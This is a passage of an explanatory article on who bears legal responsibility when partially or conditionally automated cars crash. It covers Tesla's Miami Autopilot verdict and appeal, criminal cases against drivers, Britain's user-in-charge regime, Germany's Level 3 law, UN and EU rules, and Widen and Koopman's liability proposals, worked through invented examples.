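Tesla's supporters have a stronger argument against the $200 million in punitive damages. Florida allows such damages only on clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence, and its Supreme Court has compared the required recklessness to that of manslaughter. In *Tesla v. Banner* (2025), a Florida appeals court rejected punitive damages over another fatal Autopilot crash, reasoning that the technology was state of the art, met industry standards and came with repeated warnings. Tesla calls the two cases materially identical. One difference is that Jeremy Banner was driving the Tesla in which he died, while Benavides was a bystander.

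Judge Bloom had decided before the trial that a reasonable jury could find that Tesla recklessly disregarded human life (Fortune, 2025). After her February ruling, Adam Boumel, a lawyer for the plaintiffs, said that Tesla had put Autopilot on the roads "before it was ready and before it was safe".

Even if punitive damages are allowed, $200 million may be too much. Florida generally caps punitive damages at three times the compensatory damages. Judge Bloom compared the $200 million with the full $129 million in compensatory damages, which puts it well under the cap. Tesla's supporters compare it with the company's $42.57 million share, which puts it over the cap at 4.7 times. They cite *Coates v. R.J. Reynolds*, a 2023 tobacco case in which a jury found the company 50% responsible and the Florida Supreme Court used only the company's share of the damages.

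The Chamber gives the example of a company that was 1% responsible for a $1 million loss. The company would owe $10,000 in compensation but could face $3 million in punitive damages if the cap were based on the whole loss. There is also an argument against basing the cap on the company's share. If McGee had also been drunk and the jury had cut Tesla's share to 10%, the cap would have fallen from $127.7 million to $38.7 million, although Tesla's conduct would have been the same.

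Tesla also argues that the US Constitution caps the punitive damages here at the amount of its share of the compensatory damages.

| If the appeals court... | Compensatory | Punitive | Tesla pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| upholds everything | $42.57m | $200m | $242.57m |
| caps punishment at three times Tesla's share | $42.57m | $127.71m | $170.28m |
| limits punishment to Tesla's share | $42.57m | $42.57m | $85.14m |
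| removes the punishment | $42.57m | $0 | $42.57m |
| enters judgment for Tesla | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Tesla wants the compensatory damages reduced as well, since the jury gave Angulo $70 million when his lawyers had asked for $54 million. The court could also order a new trial. Tesla says Elon Musk's predictions about self-driving, evidence about other crashes and accusations that it had hidden data prejudiced the jury. The last claim has become harder to defend. Electrek reported that Judge Bloom sanctioned Tesla in October 2025 for "willful" violations. The company had told the plaintiffs that certain crash data did not exist, and an outside researcher then recovered it.

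### Trials that Tesla won

Juries sided with Tesla in two California trials in 2023. In the first, Justine Hsu said that Autopilot had swerved her Model S into a curb on a Los Angeles street and that the airbag had broken her jaw. The jury awarded her nothing. Jurors said afterwards that Tesla had clearly warned that the car could not drive itself, and they blamed driver distraction.

The other case concerned Micah Lee, who died when his Model 3 left a highway and hit a tree. Two passengers, Lindsay Molander and her eight-year-old son, survived and sued. Tesla argued that Lee had been drinking and that there was no evidence he had turned Autopilot on, according to Fortune (2023). The jury found for Tesla after four days. If Autopilot was off, Lee was not supervising it, so the verdict is weak evidence of how juries judge supervisors.

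Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects Following 70-Page Summary Judgment* (2025) points out that Benavides was a third party, unlike the victims in Tesla's earlier wins. Molander and her son had not been driving either, but they had chosen to get into the car. A jury may reasonably conclude that a driver knew the terms, but it cannot conclude that about a woman standing beside the road. The Miami plaintiffs also had better evidence, including McGee's strikeouts and proof that Autopilot was on. Three trials with such different facts cannot show that juries in general have turned against Tesla.

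### What a settlement shows

Most of these disputes end without a verdict. In April 2024 Tesla settled with the family of Walter Huang, whose Model X had steered into a highway barrier in Mountain View, California, in 2018. The NTSB had blamed both the limits of Autopilot and Huang's distraction, probably by a game on his phone. A jury decision would have been useful because the software made the steering error and the driver failed to correct it, but the settlement was confidential and no court divided the fault. Tesla has settled other Autopilot suits since the Miami verdict.

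A company may settle because it thinks it is at fault, or because trials are expensive and unpredictable. Before the Miami trial, Tesla turned down an offer to settle for $60 million, Electrek (2026) reported. If we ignore legal fees and the effect on other lawsuits, accepting would have made financial sense if Tesla had put the chance of a $243 million verdict at more than about one in four. It could have believed that it would probably win and still have been wise to pay. (If the appeals court removes the punitive damages, Tesla will have done better by refusing.)

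The amount of a settlement is also hard to interpret because it depends on the victim's losses, the insurance available and how badly each side wants to avoid a trial. Tesla may pay extra to keep its internal documents out of court. A driver like McGee may pay much less than his share of the fault because he can't afford $86 million.

### Criminal cases against drivers

Prosecutors have charged drivers, but a plea usually ends the case before a jury can compare the driver's conduct with the manufacturer's. On December 29, 2019, Kevin Aziz Riad's Model S left a freeway in Gardena, near Los Angeles, with Autopilot on. It ran a red light at 74 mph and hit a Honda Civic, killing both people inside. Los Angeles County prosecutors charged him with two counts of vehicular manslaughter, apparently the first US felony case against a driver using a widely sold partial automation system.

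To convict Riad of a felony, prosecutors had to prove that he drove with gross negligence and that this caused the deaths. In California, gross negligence means more than ordinary inattention or a mistake in judgment. The driver has to act so recklessly that he creates a high risk of death or serious injury, and a reasonable person would have to know that acting this way creates that risk. In the invented example, Ruth's two-second glance at the navigation screen would probably not qualify.

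Most of the evidence at Riad's preliminary hearing was about what he could have done to avoid the crash. Signs at the end of the freeway told drivers to slow down, and he had not touched the brake pedal in the six minutes before the crash. The car's sensors indicated that he had a hand on the wheel, so he was apparently doing what Autopilot checked for. The judge found enough evidence for a trial.

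Riad pleaded no contest instead of going to trial, and in 2023 a judge sentenced him to two years of probation for a crime that can carry up to six years in prison. The sentence alone does not show that the court was lenient because he was using Autopilot. Judges also consider a defendant's record and plea, and they sometimes give probation to drivers of ordinary cars who kill someone. Rafaela Vasquez, the Uber operator in Tempe, also received probation after a plea, so her case does not settle whether automation led to a lighter sentence either.

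Prosecutors have an easier task when the offense does not require a death. In 2018 a British court banned a man from driving for 18 months after he moved into the passenger seat of his Tesla on the M1 motorway while Autopilot steered. He pleaded guilty to dangerous driving. There was no crash, so nobody had to ask whether he could have prevented one, and he had plainly put the controls out of reach.

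### Ability or agreement

Courts consider both whether the driver could have intervened and whether he had agreed to supervise the car. A driver who had no time to react has a defense to a negligence claim, whatever he agreed to when he turned the software on, because more care would not have prevented the harm. His agreement is mainly evidence that he knew what he had to do. It can also help the manufacturer, as it seems to have done with the jurors in Hsu's case.

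McGee knew that watching the road was his responsibility, and he had 11 seconds in which to do it. Both facts counted against him in Miami, so we can't infer from his 67% share of the fault how much weight the jury gave to each. We also can't infer how a jury would treat a driver who was watching the road but realized too late that the car would not stop. Most of the Volvo volunteers who hit the garbage bag or the inflatable car were watching the road.

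Such a driver would need evidence of when the hazard became visible, when the car should have responded and how quickly attentive people react in that situation. The manufacturer would hold much of that evidence, as it did in Miami. If she settles early or pleads guilty, as many drivers do, no court will examine whether she could have stopped the car.

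## Laws and proposals that limit the supervisor's liability

Because most crash cases end in a settlement or a plea, drivers would be better protected by rules that state in advance what they must notice, how long they have to respond, and who is liable for the harm if they fail. At Level 2, the supervisor must notice every hazard, must respond in whatever time the situation allows, and is liable as the driver. British, German and international rules require less of people whose cars meet a higher standard. Two American scholars want to extend some of this protection to Level 2.

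### Britain's user-in-charge

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* separates cars that can drive themselves "safely and legally" from cars that can't. A car passes this test only if nobody has to watch it or the road, ready to step in immediately, so a Level 2 car fails by definition. The safety principles under the Act must aim for cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", according to the government's *Explanatory Notes* (2024). That is a higher standard than average human driving, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or texting.

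The Act follows a 2022 report by the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, the official bodies that recommend changes to the law. The Commissions refused to call a car self-driving if its safety depended on the user's monitoring. They relied on research showing that people are bad at watching passively, and thought it unfair to blame someone for missing a hazard after telling her she didn't need to look for it. They would rely on the user only to respond to a clear signal that left her enough time. Tesla's Autopilot fell outside their proposal because it is Level 2, as Input's *UK says drivers in self-driving cars shouldn't be liable for accidents* noted.

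While an authorized self-driving feature is on, the person in the driver's seat is the "user-in-charge". *Criminal liability for vehicle use* (2024), Part 2 of the Act, defines this as someone who is in the car and in a position to control it but is not controlling it. The user-in-charge commits no offense arising from the way the car drives, so the state cannot convict her if the car speeds, runs a red light or kills a pedestrian by driving dangerously.

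Instead, every authorized car must have an "authorised self-driving entity", usually the manufacturer or software developer, which is responsible for how it drives (law firm SHMA's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on*). Regulators can fine this company or withdraw the car's authorization, and hiding safety information can be a crime, but the company doesn't simply face the criminal charge a driver would have faced. A 2018 British law requires the car's insurer to compensate the victim and lets the insurer recover the money from whoever was at fault. This is close to Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin's idea of insurance without blame.

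Until the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* is fully implemented, a British driver whose car steers itself is still responsible as its driver. The Act became law on May 20, 2024, but its definition of the user-in-charge did not take effect then. In June 2025 the government said it would implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027.

### When the immunity ends

The user-in-charge has to notice only a transition demand, or takeover request. The demand starts a transition period, during which the car must keep driving safely. The Act doesn't specify the period's length in seconds, but it must be long enough for a person to prepare and take control. *Automated Vehicles Act*, by the law firm Shoosmiths, gives the end of this period as the main example of when the user becomes liable again.

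If the user doesn't respond, the car must still cope safely, for example by stopping. If it fails to and an offense results, the user keeps her immunity.

The Act also protects a user who takes over before a collision but too late to avoid it. Suppose the car swerves toward a cyclist and the user grabs the wheel half a second before the collision. She is no longer the user-in-charge when the car hits the cyclist, because she is controlling it. But she is still immune if the collision results from what the car did before she took over and she has since driven as a careful and competent driver would. This answers Elish's complaint that, after a handover, the operator takes the blame because she happened to be in control at the end.

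The user has to prove that she was the user-in-charge and that the transition period had not ended. This may be difficult, because she will probably need the car's own records. If she argues that the car mishandled its fallback, she needs only enough evidence to raise the issue, and the prosecution must then disprove it beyond reasonable doubt.

For most other purposes, the law still treats her as the driver. She must hold a license and be sober, because the immunity covers how the car drives, not her condition. She is responsible for unpaid tolls, and for an illegally parked car if she chooses to leave it. She loses the immunity if she tampers with the car to make the feature work where it shouldn't. It will also be a crime to use the feature if the car was obviously in a dangerous state when the feature was switched on, with a maximum sentence of life imprisonment if somebody dies.

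The Act would not protect the man who moved to the passenger seat of his Tesla on the M1, even if his car were authorized, because a user who moves out of reach of the controls is still legally the driver. If nobody else can reach the controls, he also commits a new offense of using a vehicle without a driver or licensed oversight.

### Germany and the ten-second rule

Germany has had a law on Level 3 since 2017. Its Road Traffic Act lets the driver turn away from the road while the system drives. But he must stay alert enough to take over without delay when the system issues a takeover request, or when he recognizes, or should recognize from obvious circumstances, that the system can no longer work as intended.

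The second duty requires more of a German driver than the British Act requires of a user-in-charge. If a tire bursts or snow covers the windshield and the car gives no warning, a German court could decide that he should have noticed. The law allows him to read, so "obvious" presumably means obvious to someone who is reading, but that still leaves much room for dispute. The person who keeps the car must compensate victims through compulsory insurance even if nobody was careless, and the law doubles the usual limits on this compensation when an automated system was driving.

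EU countries write their own criminal law on these questions. Gless and Ligeti noted that criminal liability played no role in the EU's package of initiatives on automated driving.

UN Regulation 157, an international technical standard that Germany and many other countries apply, sets rules for Level 3 cars on motorways. The car must check that the driver is in the seat, belted and available. When it asks the driver to take over (a "transition demand"), it keeps driving and makes the warning more forceful within 4 seconds. If the driver still hasn't responded after 10 seconds, the car may begin a fallback stop, switching on the hazard lights and slowing down, normally at no more than 4 m/s². It may begin the stop sooner after a serious failure.

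At 100 km/h (27.8 meters per second), the 10 seconds take up 278 meters and the fallback stop another

27.8² / (2 × 4) ≈ 97 meters.

When the end of the approved stretch of motorway is known in advance, the car must therefore issue the takeover demand at least 375 meters before it, so that the car can stop in time if nobody responds. A sudden obstacle may leave much less room, in which case the regulation requires the car to brake by itself as hard as necessary. A manufacturer therefore cannot use the demand as a substitute for braking.

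Regulation 157 governs how cars are built, not who is guilty or who pays. But a driver who took over within 10 seconds could use it as evidence that he did everything expected of him. William Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, and the safety engineer Philip Koopman asked in Jurist's *Level 3 Automated Vehicles and Criminal Law* (2023) whether 10 seconds is always enough. A car might hand over control in a position from which no reasonable driver could recover. The British Act addresses this case directly by comparing the person's actions with what a careful driver would have done.

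In June 2026 the UN also adopted its first global rules for fully autonomous vehicles, which take effect in January 2027. They require manufacturers to test their systems, undergo audits of how they manage safety, and monitor the cars in use, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). The rules are meant for cars that need no supervisor, so they do not protect someone in Ruth's position.

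### Level 2 drivers and the EU's new product law

UN Regulation 171, the equivalent standard for Level 2, instead keeps the driver responsible throughout. The car must monitor her, warn her if she stops paying attention, and eventually slow down and stop if she ignores the warnings. This gives her some protection against her own lapses, but no period in which someone else is responsible for the driving. A newer version of the regulation could open the EU and Britain to Tesla's renamed software, according to Salisbury (2026), in *Tesla Assisted Driving the FSD rebrand aims to unlock Europe*.

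The EU's new Product Liability Directive changes who pays when a Level 2 car is defective. It covers products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. Older cars stay under the rules of 1985. The new directive treats software as a product and makes several changes that would matter in Ruth's case:

- The manufacturer can be liable for failing to supply a software update that the car needed to stay safe. The manager who postponed the fix for the tar problem would be a good example.
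- A court can order the company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the company refuses.
- If technical complexity makes a defect excessively hard to prove, a court can presume one once the victim has shown that it is likely.
- The manufacturer cannot pay the victim less because somebody else was also at fault.

The last rule isn't entirely new, but it differs sharply from the Miami verdict, in which Tesla owed only its own 33% of the compensatory damages. Under the directive, the cyclist in Ruth's case could claim everything except his own 10% share from the manufacturer, which could then try to recover Ruth's share from her under national law. So the directive makes it easier for the cyclist to get paid, but it doesn't free Ruth from liability or affect whether a prosecutor charges her.

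### American law

The United States has no national rule on who is responsible for a car that drives itself, and state laws differ. Florida's traffic code treats an automated driving system as the operator of the vehicle while it is on, even with a person aboard. Since July 2026, California police have been able to send the manufacturer a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. But Koopman points out in *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety* that such laws generally apply only from Level 3 upward. George McGee could not have used Florida's rule, because Autopilot is Level 2.

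Level 3 users can't be sure of their legal position either. Widen and Koopman warned in Jurist that the manufacturer's label does not bind a criminal court. A court could convict someone for a crash that happened while he was reading, even if the manufacturer had told him he could read. A company's promise to accept liability wouldn't necessarily protect him, and in *Robotaxi Companies Must Always Pay*, Changing Lanes withdrew its earlier praise of Mercedes for accepting it.

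Lawyers disagree about how much existing law protects drivers who use Level 2 systems. Robertson (2024), in *Litigating Partial Autonomy*, argues that manufacturers are probably wrong to claim that the driver is fully responsible. She reasons that manufacturers worked hard to make the public trust these systems, and that product liability law offers a way to make them share responsibility when that trust is misplaced. *Driving Uncertainty*, in the technology law review MTLR, calls product liability claims "unpromising" because the victim has to prove that the car was defective. The Miami verdict supports Robertson, but it is one case and Tesla has appealed. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *Self-driving vehicles liability assignment in crashes and violations*, expects courts to keep deciding liability case by case until Congress or the states write clearer rules.

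### The "awkward middle"

Widen and Koopman have written such rules for states to adopt. The rules would treat the software as a "Computer Driver" whenever it is steering, and hold it to the standard of an attentive, unimpaired person. If it drove worse than that and hurt someone, the manufacturer would be liable for negligence.

Koopman (2023), in *A Liability (Duty of Care) Approach for Automated Vehicles in Three Parts*, wants to use negligence for everyday crashes and keep product liability for its usual role. This would make lawsuits much simpler. A pedestrian hit by a person who ran a red light doesn't have to explain why the driver made the mistake, but if software does the same thing, a pedestrian who relies on product liability may need experts to find the defect. Koopman made the same case to Congress in *Written Testimony of Dr. Philip Koopman* (2023), where he also asked for a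 clear transfer of responsibility between computer and human at every level of automation.

Widen and Koopman (2023), in *The Awkward Middle for Automated Vehicles*, divide driving into four modes. In conventional mode, the person drives and is responsible. They argue that the company should be responsible in autonomous mode, because nobody needs to supervise, and in testing mode, because the company is trying out unfinished software. The awkward middle is supervisory mode, which includes both Level 2 and Level 3, where a person and a computer share the work.

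Koopman explained to AutoVision News (*The Moral Crumple Zone*) that in supervisory mode, the manufacturer is responsible for the driving while the computer steers. Responsibility can return to the human if the car signals her to take over or if she ignores a warning from the driver monitoring system. In both cases she has a 10-second "safe harbor" in which to regain control. The draft statute in Widen and Koopman (2024), *Liability Rules for Automated Vehicle*, rules out any fault on the human's part "as a matter of law" during a set portion of the handover, so a jury could not assign her a percentage of the fault for being slow.

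This matters most in the few states where an injured person recovers no damages if she was even slightly at fault. Widen and Koopman also think precise limits on the human's fault would help other victims. Without such limits, a company might use the complicated relationship between driver and software to avoid paying anyone.

The human must also intervene without being asked if she could reasonably be expected to know she needed to. For example, if the car drives toward a flooded road in plain view, she must act without waiting for an alert. But if the system fails silently and she had no reasonable way to recognize the failure, the manufacturer stays responsible, because the 10-second clock has not started. Under ordinary Level 2 rules, by contrast, the human is responsible by default.

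| Rule | What the person must notice | Time to respond | Who answers for the driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, authorized car (not yet in force) | A transition demand | The transition period | The company, then the user once the period ends |
| Germany, Level 3 | A takeover request or an obvious problem | "Without delay" | The keeper's insurer pays; the driver is also liable if at fault |
| Widen and Koopman's proposal | A request, a monitoring warning or a reasonably knowable danger | 10 seconds after a request or warning | The manufacturer, until responsibility passes to the human |
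| Ordinary Level 2 | Every hazard | Whatever the road allows | The driver, and the manufacturer if the car was defective |

### A request four seconds before impact

In another invented example, Ruth's car is driving itself on a motorway at 100 km/h while she reads email on the car's screen. A broken-down truck in her lane comes into view 10 seconds before the car will reach it. The car doesn't recognize the truck until 4 seconds before impact, when it sounds a takeover request and continues at the same speed. Ruth brakes hard 2.7 seconds later, about the average takeover time in experiments, but the crash still injures the truck's driver.

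When the request comes, the truck is 111 meters away. Hard braking from this speed takes about 55 meters on a dry road, so Ruth had to brake within 2 seconds to stop in time. She brakes after 2.7 seconds and hits the truck at about 60 km/h. Even if she had reacted in 2.1 seconds, the average in an experiment that gave drivers a 5-second warning, she would have hit it at about 20 km/h. She might have steered around it, but only if the next lane was free and she had time to check.

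She has committed no driving offense under the British Act, assuming it is in force and the car is authorized. The car caused the danger while she was the user-in-charge, and a careful driver who took over at that point would also have braked hard. If she had kept reading until the impact, she would still be immune as long as the transition period was longer than 4 seconds. The insurer compensates the truck driver, and the regulator can ask the company why its car failed to detect a truck for 6 seconds.

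**Under Widen and Koopman's proposal**, Ruth isn't at fault for responding too slowly, because the crash happens 6 seconds before the safe harbor ends. An attentive person would have seen the truck and stopped, so the Computer Driver was negligent and the manufacturer pays. If the monitoring system had warned Ruth 20 seconds before impact to look up and she had ignored it, responsibility would have passed to her 10 seconds before impact, just as the truck came into view. The proposal deals mainly with compensation, so a state would also need to change its criminal law to rule out a prosecution.

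**Under ordinary Level 2 rules**, Ruth had to watch the road even before the request, so the 4 seconds hardly matter. She had 10 seconds to see the truck and could have waited 8 of them before braking. She was therefore negligent, and a prosecutor might charge her. The truck driver can also sue the manufacturer but has to prove a defect, and a jury might then divide the fault, as one did in Miami.

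The same conduct has three different legal results. The difference is partly justified, because she would have been told she could look away in a car authorized in Britain and told not to in a Level 2 car.

The case is harder under all these rules if Ruth is watching the road and sees the truck but, like many of the Volvo volunteers, realizes too late that the car won't slow down. The British Act still protects her. Under Level 2 rules, she would have to persuade a court that a careful supervisor would also have waited. Under Widen and Koopman's proposal, her liability depends on when she should have known that she needed to act. A court that applied this duty strictly might find her at fault because she saw the truck, yet excuse her if she had been reading. To avoid rewarding inattention, the court would have to ask what a reasonable supervisor would have known, whether or not Ruth was looking.

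The 10-second limit is also awkward when the request comes just over 10 seconds before impact. Suppose Ruth has 11 seconds' warning and ignores it completely. If she cannot be at fault during the first 10 seconds, she becomes responsible with 1 second left, when she can no longer stop. It would be odd to excuse her for that reason, and a well-drafted statute would let a court count the time she wasted during the grace period once that period had ended.

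### Prices and delays

Manufacturers could respond to greater liability by raising prices. Nobody seems to have measured by how much, but Tesla's figures allow a rough estimate. Tesla reports one major collision per 5.3 million miles with supervised Full Self-Driving, so someone who drives 12,000 miles a year with the software on would have one about every 440 years. If we assume each collision costs $250,000 on average, the manufacturer would need to set aside about $570 a year per car, roughly half the price of an annual subscription to the software.

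The true cost could be much higher, because this estimate leaves out minor crashes, legal fees and punitive damages. But cheaper insurance for drivers should offset part of it. BYD hasn't published what its free cover in China costs.

Bertolini and Riccaboni (2020), in *Grounding the case for a European approach*, argue that Europe's existing framework already delays innovation and that liability rules affect which kinds of automation companies develop. This is nearly the opposite of the worry that limiting the supervisor's liability would lead manufacturers to delay useful technology. Bertolini and Riccaboni favor naming a single responsible party in advance, so that victims know whom to claim from. Their argument is based on a legal and economic analysis of incentives, not on measurements of what happened when a country changed its law.

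Mercedes and BMW have both retreated from Level 3 despite Germany's 2017 law, which suggests that legal clarity is not enough. Both gave commercial reasons, so their retreat lends little support to the idea that manufacturers' liability is the main obstacle to Level 3, though two cases are too few to isolate the law's effect.

### Careless drivers

It seems plausible that a driver who knows the manufacturer will pay would watch the road less carefully, especially where a crash would be minor and unlikely to hurt her. But no experiment has compared supervisors under different liability rules, and the present rules do not keep people attentive. McGee and the Volvo drivers in the IIHS study were fully responsible for their cars and were still often distracted, though they might have behaved even worse without the threat of liability.

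Lawmakers can also keep the penalties for carelessness while limiting the blame for crashes. The British Act leaves drunk users open to prosecution, and Widen and Koopman would make a driver responsible once she had ignored the monitor for 10 seconds. Their proposal depends on accurate monitoring. Ford's system classified the San Antonio driver as attentive while he was looking at a map, so a rule that relied on its warnings would have protected him from liability for too long.

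### Staying at Level 2

If manufacturers are liable for Level 3 cars but drivers are liable for Level 2 cars, a company has a reason to keep calling its car Level 2 no matter how well it drives. Koopman calls this the "Level 2 Loophole". The level depends on the manufacturer's stated intention, not on anything a regulator can measure, so two cars with identical software could fall under different laws. He adds that a company might have one remote worker watch ten cars that have no steering wheels and claim that this makes them Level 2.

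The evidence that companies choose Level 2 systems to avoid liability is circumstantial. Mercedes and BMW may have shifted toward capable Level 2 systems for that reason, but they might also have done so because the software still made too many mistakes to drive unsupervised, or because customers preferred a cheaper system that assists them everywhere to a more expensive one that lets them stop supervising only in traffic jams.

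Britain's Act does not close the loophole, because a manufacturer that never applies for authorization avoids the duties that come with it and can keep the driver responsible. But the Act does create offenses for marketing an unauthorized car in a way that could make people think it drives itself.

Widen and Koopman's proposal would remove more of the incentive to call a car Level 2 instead of Level 3, since the car would be in supervisory mode either way. Koopman would also consider a Level 2 car defective in design if it made errors that an ordinary supervisor could not reasonably correct. He gives the example of a car that stops at 999 stop signs in a row and drives through the next one. Under his rule, a manufacturer could still require the driver to supervise, but it would have to show that ordinary people could catch the mistakes its car was likely to make.
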